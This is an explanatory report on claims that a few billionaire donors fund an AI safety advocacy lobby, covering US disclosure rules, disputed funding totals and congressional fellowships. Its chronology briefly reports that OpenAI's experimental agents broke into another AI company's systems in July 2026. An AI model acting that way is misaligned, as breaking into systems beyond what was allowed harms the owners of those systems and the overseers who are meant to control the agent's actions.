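# Accusations that billionaires fund an AI safety lobby, and the disputes over who discloses their money

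## What is the accusation, and what background does it need?

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments or the public to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as its use in building weapons, the loss of human control over it and, at the extreme, human extinction. Their work is separate from technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, but the same donors often fund both. Since 2023, journalists, venture capitalists, AI companies and, more recently, senior US officials have described the advocacy as an influence network funded by a few rich donors. Safety groups answer that most of their funding is on the public record, that their concerns are sincere, and that the AI industry itself spends heavily on politics.

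Many of the donors belong to effective altruism (EA) or are close to it. EA is a loose movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its ideas go back to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* dates its institutions to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to start the charity evaluator GiveWell. AI became a major cause later, chiefly among "longtermists". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes them as people who make protecting future generations from catastrophe a top priority.

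EA has no leader, and its boundaries are vague. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was a key figure in its early days but now keeps his distance, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Whether his money is "EA money" depends on which ties to the movement are counted. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* counts an old account on the movement's online forum as a tie. A large grant from an EA foundation is a much stronger tie, and a tally that mixes the two will look more damning than it should.

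### The parties

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are by most accounts the largest donors. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gives on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a legally separate grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, finances many safety groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking process. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants. Sam Bankman-Fried was a large donor until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022; he is now in prison for fraud. New donors may soon give more than all of these. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts at $112 billion at the price of the company's stock-market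 debut.

The recipients include campaigners such as Encode AI and organisations such as Redwood Research that study and test AI systems. Public First Action, a political nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, also receives money from the AI industry. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* reported that the company gave the same amount again in July.

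The two AI companies that matter most are Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues for some regulation of its own industry, and its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to GiveWell's Karnofsky. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has fought some of the safety groups in court filings, but it also took EA money, a reported $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, back Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes restrictive AI rules. David Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as President Trump's former AI czar and continuing adviser. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other officials joined him in September 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked EA's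 "sanctimonious rhetoric" and his under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous".

### The charge at full strength

The accusers say that a few technology billionaires pay for nearly every stage of turning a worry about AI into a law. They say the same donors fund the institutes that publish the forecasts, the fellows who advise legislators, the reporters who cover the subject, the evaluators who investigate accidents and the campaigners who organise open letters. These people then cite one another as independent confirmation. A legislator hears many people agree and has no easy way to learn that one or two donors fund most of them. An AI company with personal ties to the same circle would also profit from the rules they all demand. The accusers conclude that legislators should discount the agreement because the donors bought it.

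Several critics each make part of this case. In November 2025, Sacks alleged that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. She calls this a "top down" movement. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, claims more soberly that the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically" and that the funding has influenced research, public discussion and political decisions.

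Critics on the left make different accusations. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that a movement which promised to help distant strangers increasingly pays its own members. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the AI companies themselves benefit. He says tobacco firms responded to the threat of regulation by casting doubt on present harms, whereas AI firms fill the debate with possible future ones.

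These accounts are hard to reconcile. Sacks describes donors as ideologues who are hurting the industry, while Kayser-Bril describes companies as cynics who are helping themselves. Both could be right about different people, but evidence for one claim doesn't support the other, which is the main reason to examine them separately.

### Five claims and the evidence each one needs

The accusation contains five claims: that the money comes from a few people, that it is hidden, that it creates a false appearance of public concern, that it serves companies' commercial interests, and that it makes the recipients' statements unreliable.

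Concentration is the easiest to check, because it is a matter of arithmetic. A large total for one donor proves little unless it is compared with all the money in the field or with a particular recipient's budget. What the total includes also matters. The $1 billion that Sacks cited covers efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, which include laboratory research as well as advocacy, so it doesn't measure the size of a lobby.

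To show that the money is hidden, an accuser has to compare what each organisation discloses with what it received. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt put EA spending on the field at half a billion dollars, but she drew on publicly available data, including EA organisations' own websites, so the grants she found there were not secret. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* objects that when fellowships place reporters in newsrooms, a reader who sees a familiar byline cannot tell that a foundation paid for the story. That can be true even when the grant is listed in a public database.

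The claim that concern was manufactured is much harder to establish, because it is a claim about cause. Sacks pointed to polling in which 83% of respondents in China, against 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's spending, so that spending may not explain the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the public's worries do not closely match the donors' message. The concern does exist, since 63% of Americans in a Politico poll that Forlini cites saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but a poll like that cannot show where the belief came from. Showing that would require tracking opinion over time against both the campaigns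 and events, and some evidence that people who met the campaigns changed their minds more than people who did not.

The usual evidence of commercial interest is timing. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published an essay on AI's existential dangers, though investors may have had other reasons. Better evidence would show which firms a given rule burdens, which it spares, and what the company asked for in private. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi counters that AI companies discourage their own employees from talking about extinction, which would be odd if the warnings were marketing. This is evidence against a general plan to sell fear, but weaker evidence against the narrower suspicion that a company wants one particular rule.

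The last claim, unreliability, matters most to a legislator and has the least direct evidence. The Dossier argues that "He who pays for the beat will, given enough time, shape the beat." That may be true, but funders also choose people who already agree with them, and from outside, a grant that changed someone's mind looks the same as one given to someone who already agreed. To tell them apart, one would compare what people said before and after they were funded, compare funded with unfunded experts on the same question, or look for errors in the funded work that favor the donor.

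Proving any of the five would not settle whether advanced AI is dangerous. As Adelstein told Roytburg, a risk does not become less real because some rich people believe in it. A donor with bad motives can still be right. But who paid can still matter when an argument rests on an expert's judgement, such as a 10% chance of extinction, rather than on an experiment that others can repeat and check. Listeners then have to trust the expert, so it is fair to ask about the expert's interests. The same applies to an investor in OpenAI who judges the risk to be negligible.

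### What US law makes each group disclose

Suppose a donor has $1 million to spend on AI policy. She can give it to a 501(c)(3) charity and deduct the gift from her taxable income. The charity may lobby within limits but may not support or oppose candidates. Each year it files Form 990, a public return showing its income, spending, senior salaries and lobbying costs. The form's Schedule B lists large donors, usually those who gave $5,000 or more. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives their names, but the charity may remove them from the public copy, so the public may learn only that somebody gave $1 million.

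Her name may still appear in public records on the giving side. If she gives through her own private foundation, its tax return, Form 990-PF, must list every grant and recipient, so a reader who knows where to look will find the $1 million there, often a year or so later. If she uses a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which she recommends grants, the sponsor reports the grant as its own, and her name appears in neither the sponsor's public return nor the recipient's.

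Lobbying reports reveal little about who funds the lobbying. Organisations that employ lobbyists file them with Congress every quarter, stating the issues, the chambers and agencies they approached, and roughly what they spent. They must name any outside organisation that helps both to fund the lobbying and to direct it, but not an individual who only gives money.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare group, would give her more political reach. It may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. It too files a public Form 990, but since 2020 the IRS has not required it to give donors' names on Schedule B, so her name stays in the group's own records. If the group buys election advertisements itself, it must report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and name the people who gave for that purpose, but not those who gave for general purposes.

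A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. It must report to the FEC the name and employer of everyone who gives more than $200 in a year, with the dates and amounts. Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, and Baeza Garcia (2026) could name him and the sum in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

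A donor who wants to influence an election anonymously can combine two of these vehicles. She gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4), which gives $1 million to a super PAC. The super PAC then names the 501(c)(4) as its donor, as the law requires. Federal law forbids contributing in another person's name, but the ban is hard to apply to a general gift to a group that later decides how to spend it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes this arrangement at Public First Action. The article notes that Leading the Future named all of its super PAC's donors but also finances a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which keeps its donors' names private.

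These disclosure rules are only a legal minimum. Coefficient Giving and the SFF publish lists of grants that are easier to search than any tax return, so the fact that the law did not require a grant to be disclosed does not mean that nobody disclosed it.

### Dark money, capture and astroturfing

Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. The term covers the $1 million that reached a super PAC through a 501(c)(4), but not a grant that a foundation lists on its website, no matter how large the grant is or how political its purpose.

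Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the firms it governs instead of the public. To prove it, an accuser must identify an actual rule, or a decision not to make one, and show that it benefits regulated firms at the public's expense and that those firms' influence brought it about. A company's support for a rule is not enough, since the rule may benefit both the company and the public. A philanthropist's influence over a regulator may be objectionable, but it is capture only if the philanthropist acts for a regulated firm or owns part of one. Some philanthropists do own stakes in such firms. Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The definition applies equally to firms that get rules weakened or blocked.

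Astroturfing is when a hidden sponsor organises a campaign and presents it as a spontaneous movement of citizens. The term requires both the concealment and the pretence. A think tank with a rich patron does not present itself as a citizens' movement, so Weiss-Blatt's "top down" description could be entirely accurate even if no astroturfing took place. A petition whose organisers name themselves and their backers is not astroturfing either, even if paid staff wrote every word. The signs of astroturfing are concealed sponsors, invented or paid supporters, and scripts that participants pass off as their own words.

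### Chronology

- **October 2023:** Politico reports that Open Philanthropy's money supports AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies.
- **December 2023:** Weiss-Blatt publishes her half-billion-dollar estimate in Techdirt.
- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches. Public First, its rival, follows within months, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, recounts.
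- **October 2025:** Sacks accuses Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, makes public a subpoena from OpenAI.
- **November 2025:** Sacks names the "Doomer Industrial Complex".
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its experimental agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Some 1,300 employees of AI companies sign a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action reach $40 million.
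- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning that, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported, sets off an online panic. Amodei calls for a slower pace of development. The Defense Department posts "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump calls fears of AI a hoax.
- **November 2026:** The midterm elections end with more than $63 million spent by Public First and at least $54 million by Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

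## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and are the figures quoted against it right?

The critics are right that a few people pay for most of this work. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna probably supplied more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, and no other donor gave nearly as much. The dollar totals quoted are less reliable. Most start from a real number, often one a funder published, but the people who repeat it tend to misstate what it covers.

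### The main funders

According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz and Tuna had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, including more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Good Ventures held roughly another $10 billion, and Moskovitz had a personal fortune of $11 billion. The largest share of their giving has gone to global health, such as malaria prevention and clean water.

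AI's share of Coefficient Giving's funding is growing fast. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people and helping new organisations start). Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so about a third went to AI safety.

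The other funders are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn's SFF made 89 grants in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises rich donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025 but has since become one of the larger funders. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund made grants for less than a year before FTX collapsed.

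| Funder | What it is | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to rich donors | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
| SFF | Grantmaking process for Tallinn's money | About $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | About $30 million | $100 million |
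| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund with many donors | About $10 million | Unknown |
| Manifund | Open grantmaking platform | $6 million | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants to individuals and new projects | $3 million | Unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit shareholder of OpenAI | None | About $250 million |

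These numbers are rough. They come from funders' announcements and grant lists, and the last column consists of plans and extrapolations. The table also leaves out FLI, government research money and AI companies' in-house safety spending. The 2025 column adds up to about $505 million, 70% of it from Coefficient.

Not all of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz. Berger wrote that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the 2025 total. Even if all of that had gone to AI safety, Good Ventures would still have paid for about $150 million of the $351 million, or 30% of the column. Its share of the column is probably much closer to 70%, because Coefficient raises a good part of its outside money for pooled funds on other causes, such as lead poisoning.

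If the 2026 projections hold, total funding will more than triple and Coefficient's share will fall to somewhat under 60%, which would slightly weaken the accusation that the money is concentrated. One of the new large donors would be a foundation whose wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, which doesn't fit the claim that the donors are ideologues who want to hurt the industry.

### How a grant is chosen and paid

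Coefficient Giving usually looks for organisations to fund rather than waiting for applications. An employee called the grant investigator studies an organisation, discusses its plans and budget, and recommends a sum. According to Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one other person. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Once a grant is approved, Good Ventures or another donor pays it, so a grant on Coefficient's website can appear under a different name in a tax return.

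Larger allocations are approved at a higher level. Coefficient's board, for instance, approved the money that Coefficient set aside in 2026 for GiveWell's recommended charities. Moskovitz therefore doesn't pick most of the grants that critics attribute to him, but he and Tuna decide how much there is to give and can rule out whole causes. They used that power in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported.

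Coefficient's staff consider it part of their job to help create organisations they think are missing, and they urge grantees to come back with bigger budgets. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. A programme called Project Tailwind looks for people who might found others. This gives some support to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's claim that the debate over existential risk did not arise organically, since some of the organisations in it exist because a funder wanted them to. It's weaker evidence that funding made people worry about AI. Irving worked on AI safety long before this grant, and people who leave an AI company to start a safety group presumably worried about the subject already.

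The SFF holds little money itself and mainly organises the process for deciding who receives Tallinn's. Several recommenders read the applications, and each estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for every applicant at different levels of funding. Tallinn sets each recommender's budget, and software allocates it in small steps according to that recommender's estimates. If a recommender thinks that a laboratory's first $200,000 would do the most good, but that its second $200,000 would do less than a campaign group's first, the software funds the laboratory first and then the campaign group. Tallinn can adjust the result.

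He is also open about the policies he wants, which include speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches. A grant from him to a campaign for one of these is plainly political money, and nobody needs to infer its purpose from the recipient's other ties.

Longview's advisers recommend grants for its clients to fund, so the public record may show the client's foundation, or only the sponsor of a donor-advised fund. Manifund gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who decide independently where the money goes, and it publishes everything.

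### Buterin's $665 million

The largest gift in the field's history came from Vitalik Buterin, who in 2021 gave FLI Shiba Inu cryptocurrency reportedly worth about $665 million. Shiba Inu had begun as a joke, and its makers had sent Buterin a huge amount unasked. Weiss-Blatt titled an article about the gift *The $665M Shitcoin Donation to the Future of Life Institute*.

Her earlier work had missed Buterin's gift. In a 2023 Techdirt article, she wrote that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of FLI's funds. For that to be true after the gift, Musk would have had to give about $6 billion, so her percentage must describe an earlier period. She later corrected the omission in a post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* preserves. She said her two totals for the field, $500 million and $883 million, had left out FLI's $665 million, and she raised them to $1.1 billion and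 $1.5 billion.

It was reasonable to count the gift, but not to value it at $665 million. A charity records donated tokens at their market price on the day it receives them. That price is close to what a seller would get for shares in a large company, but selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of a token with few serious buyers drives the price down. Shiba Inu fell sharply in May 2021 as soon as traders learned that Buterin was giving his tokens away, so FLI may have received much less than $665 million in cash. FLI has also used the money as an endowment, partly to make grants to other groups, so its yearly spending would be a better measure of its influence than the gift.

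The valuation matters because the gift makes up 57% of the $1.1 billion total. Without the gift, Weiss-Blatt's lower figure drops back to half a billion. But FLI is much closer to a lobby than most of the groups she counts. It organised the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it campaigns openly for laws. FLI's annual spending would be better evidence that rich donors pay for advocacy than a total that combines its tokens with other organisations' laboratory budgets.

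### The half-billion count and what it contains

The figure of "half a billion dollars" comes from two different counts. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article counts grants since 2014 from several funders, mainly Open Philanthropy but also the SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The newer count, on a page of her *AI Panic* newsletter, includes only money from Coefficient. David Wojick, a policy analyst who advises the campaign group CFACT, repeated the newer figure in a guest post, writing that 36 "action groups" have together received almost half a billion dollars from Coefficient and that they "raise the alarm they are being funded to address".

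The sum is believable. Longterm Wiki cites an analysis from the web forum LessWrong that put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants between 2017 and 2024 at about $336 million. Adding the $351 million for 2025 gives nearly $690 million, which may be too low. Coefficient's own figure for 2024 alone is $168 million, half the analysis's eight-year total, so the analysis probably used a narrower category or missed grants that Open Philanthropy had not yet published.

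Wojick doesn't sort the 36 "action groups" by what they do. The size and purpose of some of Coefficient's best-known grants are public, and they show how misleading that label can be.

| Recipient | Sum | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Technical research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million over two years | Technical research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data on AI progress and its economics |
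| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million (2019) | Policy research |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Drawing mathematicians into technical research |
| Center for AI Safety | About $5 million (2022) | Technical research and public advocacy |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million (2022) | Fellowships for policy advisers |

About $240 million of the $371 million in this table, or 65%, went to technical research. Another $123 million went to policy research and data, $3 million to fellowships, and $5 million to the one recipient that also campaigns in public. These grants are not a fair sample, because Coefficient picked four of them to illustrate its own growth, and an organisation that wanted to look scientific would be unlikely to pick its campaign grants. Sorting all 36 groups could show a larger share for advocacy. It would be very surprising, though,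 if most of the money paid for campaigns, because campaign groups don't need the expensive computers that laboratories do.

The $3 million for Horizon may have affected legislation more than Redwood's $70 million, because it paid for fellows who went to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. A critic could also reply that the line between research and advocacy is artificial, since campaigners quote the research and a donor who funds both is funding an argument and its delivery. That's a fair point about influence, but a critic who counts research on the safety side has to count it on the industry's side too. It isn't fair to compare a total that includes laboratories with only what AI companies spend on registered lobbyists.

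### Several different billions

On 15 September 2026, Fox News published Mizell (2026), *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*. Its summary reported that Coefficient "eyes $1B artificial intelligence push". The figure matches Coefficient's forecast for the year, but Coefficient said the money was for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, not a "regulation push". A day later, Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) described the same $1 billion as money for "AI safety, policy and advocacy", although Coefficient had mentioned neither policy nor advocacy.

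This error, the most common one, is counting research as lobbying. Correcting it doesn't necessarily mean the critics' number is too high. Coefficient pays for policy work and has just hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. If its billion dollars excludes policy grants, its total AI giving is larger than Fox News reported. Some of the fieldbuilding money may also go to training people for policy jobs. Coefficient's description doesn't show whether advocacy gets $20 million or $200 million of its AI money.

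Fox News's $1 billion also measures something different from the $1 billion that Sacks cited ten months earlier. Fortune (2025) described Sacks's figure as a running total for several donors, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. It averages about $100 million a year since 2014, whereas Coefficient's forecast covers only 2026. The $1 billion in Berger's letter is everything that Coefficient directed in 2025, including money for malaria nets. Readers who treat the three figures as the same sum will mistake a multi-year total for an annual budget, or a whole foundation's giving for its AI programme.

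Another mistake is to count commitments as spending. When Coefficient commits $70 million to Redwood over two years and $68 million to Epoch over three, the whole $138 million can end up in the 2026 total, although the two groups would receive about $58 million a year between them. During rapid growth, when a funder signs many long grants at once, the gap between what it commits and what its grantees spend becomes very wide. Most of Coefficient's grants over $20 million for catastrophic risks, a category that also includes biosecurity, date from this calendar year.

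Some committed money is never spent. Weiss-Blatt's 2023 count included the FTX Future Fund, which had promised grants that it could no longer pay when FTX went bankrupt. The bankruptcy estate then tried to recover money that recipients had already received.

### Forty billion dollars a year

The largest figure in the debate, roughly $40 billion a year, is an estimate of what AI wealth could add to American philanthropy as a whole, not to AI safety in particular. Berger gave the estimate to the news site Semafor and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web, reported that the figure was a modelled projection and not a commitment, that it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and that The Next Web had not verified it. That account is careful, but the summary that search engines and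 social networks display for the article names Coefficient and then reads "Its next $40bn a year depends on two listings." Someone who saw only the summary would think that Coefficient expected to have $40 billion a year, nearly forty times what it gave to all causes in 2025.

The figure is also easy to confuse with another of about the same size. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* values the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders at $37.8 billion, assuming that each owns about 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion and gives away 80% of the stake. (The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) The $37.8 billion is a one-off sum that the founders could take decades to give away, and its value changes with the share price. At the price of Anthropic's stock-market debut, the same pledges were worth $112 billion. Spread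 over twenty years, that would be $5.6 billion a year across all the causes the founders care about. Pirate Wires (2026) warned of "well over $100 billion in philanthropic dry powder" from the AI companies, which is also a stock of wealth rather than a yearly amount.

Critics still have good reason to watch this money. Anthropic has now gone public, so half of Berger's condition has come true. If his projection proved right and only 5% of the new giving went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the first table together expect to give in 2026.

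### Double counting and a misplaced unit

Totals for AI safety funding can count the same money more than once, because some funders give to other funders. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making its own grants in 2026, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund, that fund gives $8 million to a second fund, and the second fund gives $7 million to a laboratory, the grants in their three sets of accounts add up to $25 million, although the donor gave only $10 million.

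Weiss-Blatt's 2023 total may count some money twice, because it adds the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to those of Open Philanthropy, which had itself given to that fund. The overlap is probably small compared with half a billion dollars. Her later total has a similar weakness. It adds all of Buterin's gift to FLI to the other funders' grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna gave FLI $1 million about a decade ago. The problem will get worse as more intermediaries appear. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the SFF's method, takes money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so one of its grants could appear in four lists.

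The New American, a conservative magazine, reported that the Center for AI Safety had received a grant of "$5.2 billion" in a single year. The grant was actually about $5.2 million. The reported figure is more than the roughly $4 billion that Moskovitz and Tuna had given to all causes by late 2025.

### The defenders' low figures

People who want AI safety funding to look small can also be selective with figures. According to the LessWrong analysis, AI safety received only 12% of Open Philanthropy's $2.8 billion in grants. That percentage is a lifetime average, so quoting it today obscures a recent increase. The share was about a third in 2025, and Coefficient plans to commit nearly three times as much to AI safety in 2026.

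Counting only registered lobbying gives a much lower figure still, but leaves out most of what the critics complain about. Under US law, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if she contacts officials more than once and spends at least 20% of her working time for a client on lobbying over a three-month period. An institute could employ ten analysts who each spend 15% of their time on lobbying, the equivalent of one and a half full-time lobbyists, and have nobody to register. Reports to Congress also leave out fellowships, grants to journalists, policy papers, public campaigns and lobbying in state capitals, where much AI legislation begins. They don't cover election spending either, which grew quickly in the autumn of 2026 (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Forbes India described Moskovitz and Tuna as trying to shape the work of AI companies through "research, policy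 advocacy and even lobbying", but a count of registered lobbying would include only some of the lobbying.

Registered lobbying is too narrow a measure of AI safety advocacy, and total AI safety grants are too broad. A useful figure would cover what groups spend in a year on persuading officials and the public, including policy fellowships and campaigns but not laboratory work. For 2026, that figure is almost certainly far below $1 billion and far above the total in lobbying reports.

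### What remains unknown

Nobody outside the organisations can narrow that range with confidence. Coefficient publishes a searchable list of grants, but it doesn't divide them into research and advocacy, and many recipients do both with the same general grant. The public lists for its two main funds in this area total about $400 million in 226 grants for 2025, some $50 million more than Coefficient reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The difference might be policy grants, or it might come from rounding and grants that belong to neither category. Coefficient also makes some grants it doesn't list, and their total is not public.

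The public also can't see who several of the donors are. The published totals don't show which Longview clients paid for what within the $60 million it directed in 2025, or how much of the $200 million that Coefficient raised from outside donors went to AI. Moskovitz and Tuna keep some of their charitable money in donor-advised funds, and they have moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle whose future grants could be large. The dollar amount that FLI got for the tokens Buterin gave it is also missing.

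## What did reporters find about funded advisers in Washington?

Reporters found that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for AI advisers to work in congressional offices and federal agencies while they were shaping AI policy. The reporters did not find a bill or rule that any of these advisers had changed for a donor's benefit. Their best evidence of influence concerns the think tank RAND, whose staff sent Congress a licensing plan and helped the White House with an executive order.

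### The Horizon fellowships

Politico first reported the story on 13 October 2023, in Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to spend a year or two in a policy job.

The programme began inside Open Philanthropy. Its published grant record lists $2,869,940 in January 2022 for the first 15 fellows, about $191,000 each including training and other costs. The record also names every fellow and host. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, where one joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office and the other a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

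Most fellows trained part-time for ten weeks and then looked for a host. Fellows and offices interviewed each other, and Horizon paid the fellow only if both agreed to the match, according to its director, Remco Zwetsloot, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Most fellows received $105,000 a year, and recent graduates received $70,000, so an office with a tight budget could get a full-time expert at little or no cost.

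By October 2023 there were more than a dozen fellows. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had one. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and for the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

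Politico wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in both Congress and the executive branch. But Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus* describes the law's programme as a way for federal agencies to borrow outside experts, so other rules may allow the congressional placements.

### Which bills could the fellows have touched?

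The most important proposal was a plan by Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley to require licences for work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with it, and said only that the senator makes his own decisions. The other offices that answered described modest roles, though senators' offices have little reason to say that an outsider writes their bills. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. The Commerce Committee's fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research provisions. Heinrich's fellow worked under senior aides.

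Politico nevertheless wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". It cited photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI, and a web page listing their duties. The photographs show only that the two fellows attended. The web page, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, mentions "drafting legislation", but it is a general job description for applicants who did not yet have a host.

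Fellows can do substantial work. TechCongress, an older programme, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that one helped write an antitrust report on digital markets and another helped draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research programme. A Horizon fellow could have played a similar part in the licensing plan, but Politico couldn't establish that one did.

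### The replies, and the complaint of insinuation

Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that Horizon's founders had run the programme as consultants until they could set up their own organisation. He said that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement" even during that period.

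The programme's own documents qualify both replies. In its call for applicants, the programme sought people with interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. In a 2022 document that Politico found, it said it would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's "interests in global catastrophic risks", but promised not to expect any particular worldview. An applicant could meet these conditions and still think the fear of extinction was overblown, but someone who thought the whole subject was a distraction had little reason to apply. According to the fellowship page, any renewal also required Open Philanthropy's agreement, which gave the funder some say over who stayed.

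Neither man would say how much of Horizon's later money came from Open Philanthropy, but tax filings have since given a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles the filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. Another $14 million, or 47%, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both sponsor donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show whose money it was. The complaint that Horizon's backers are hidden is stronger for this $14 million than for the original grant.

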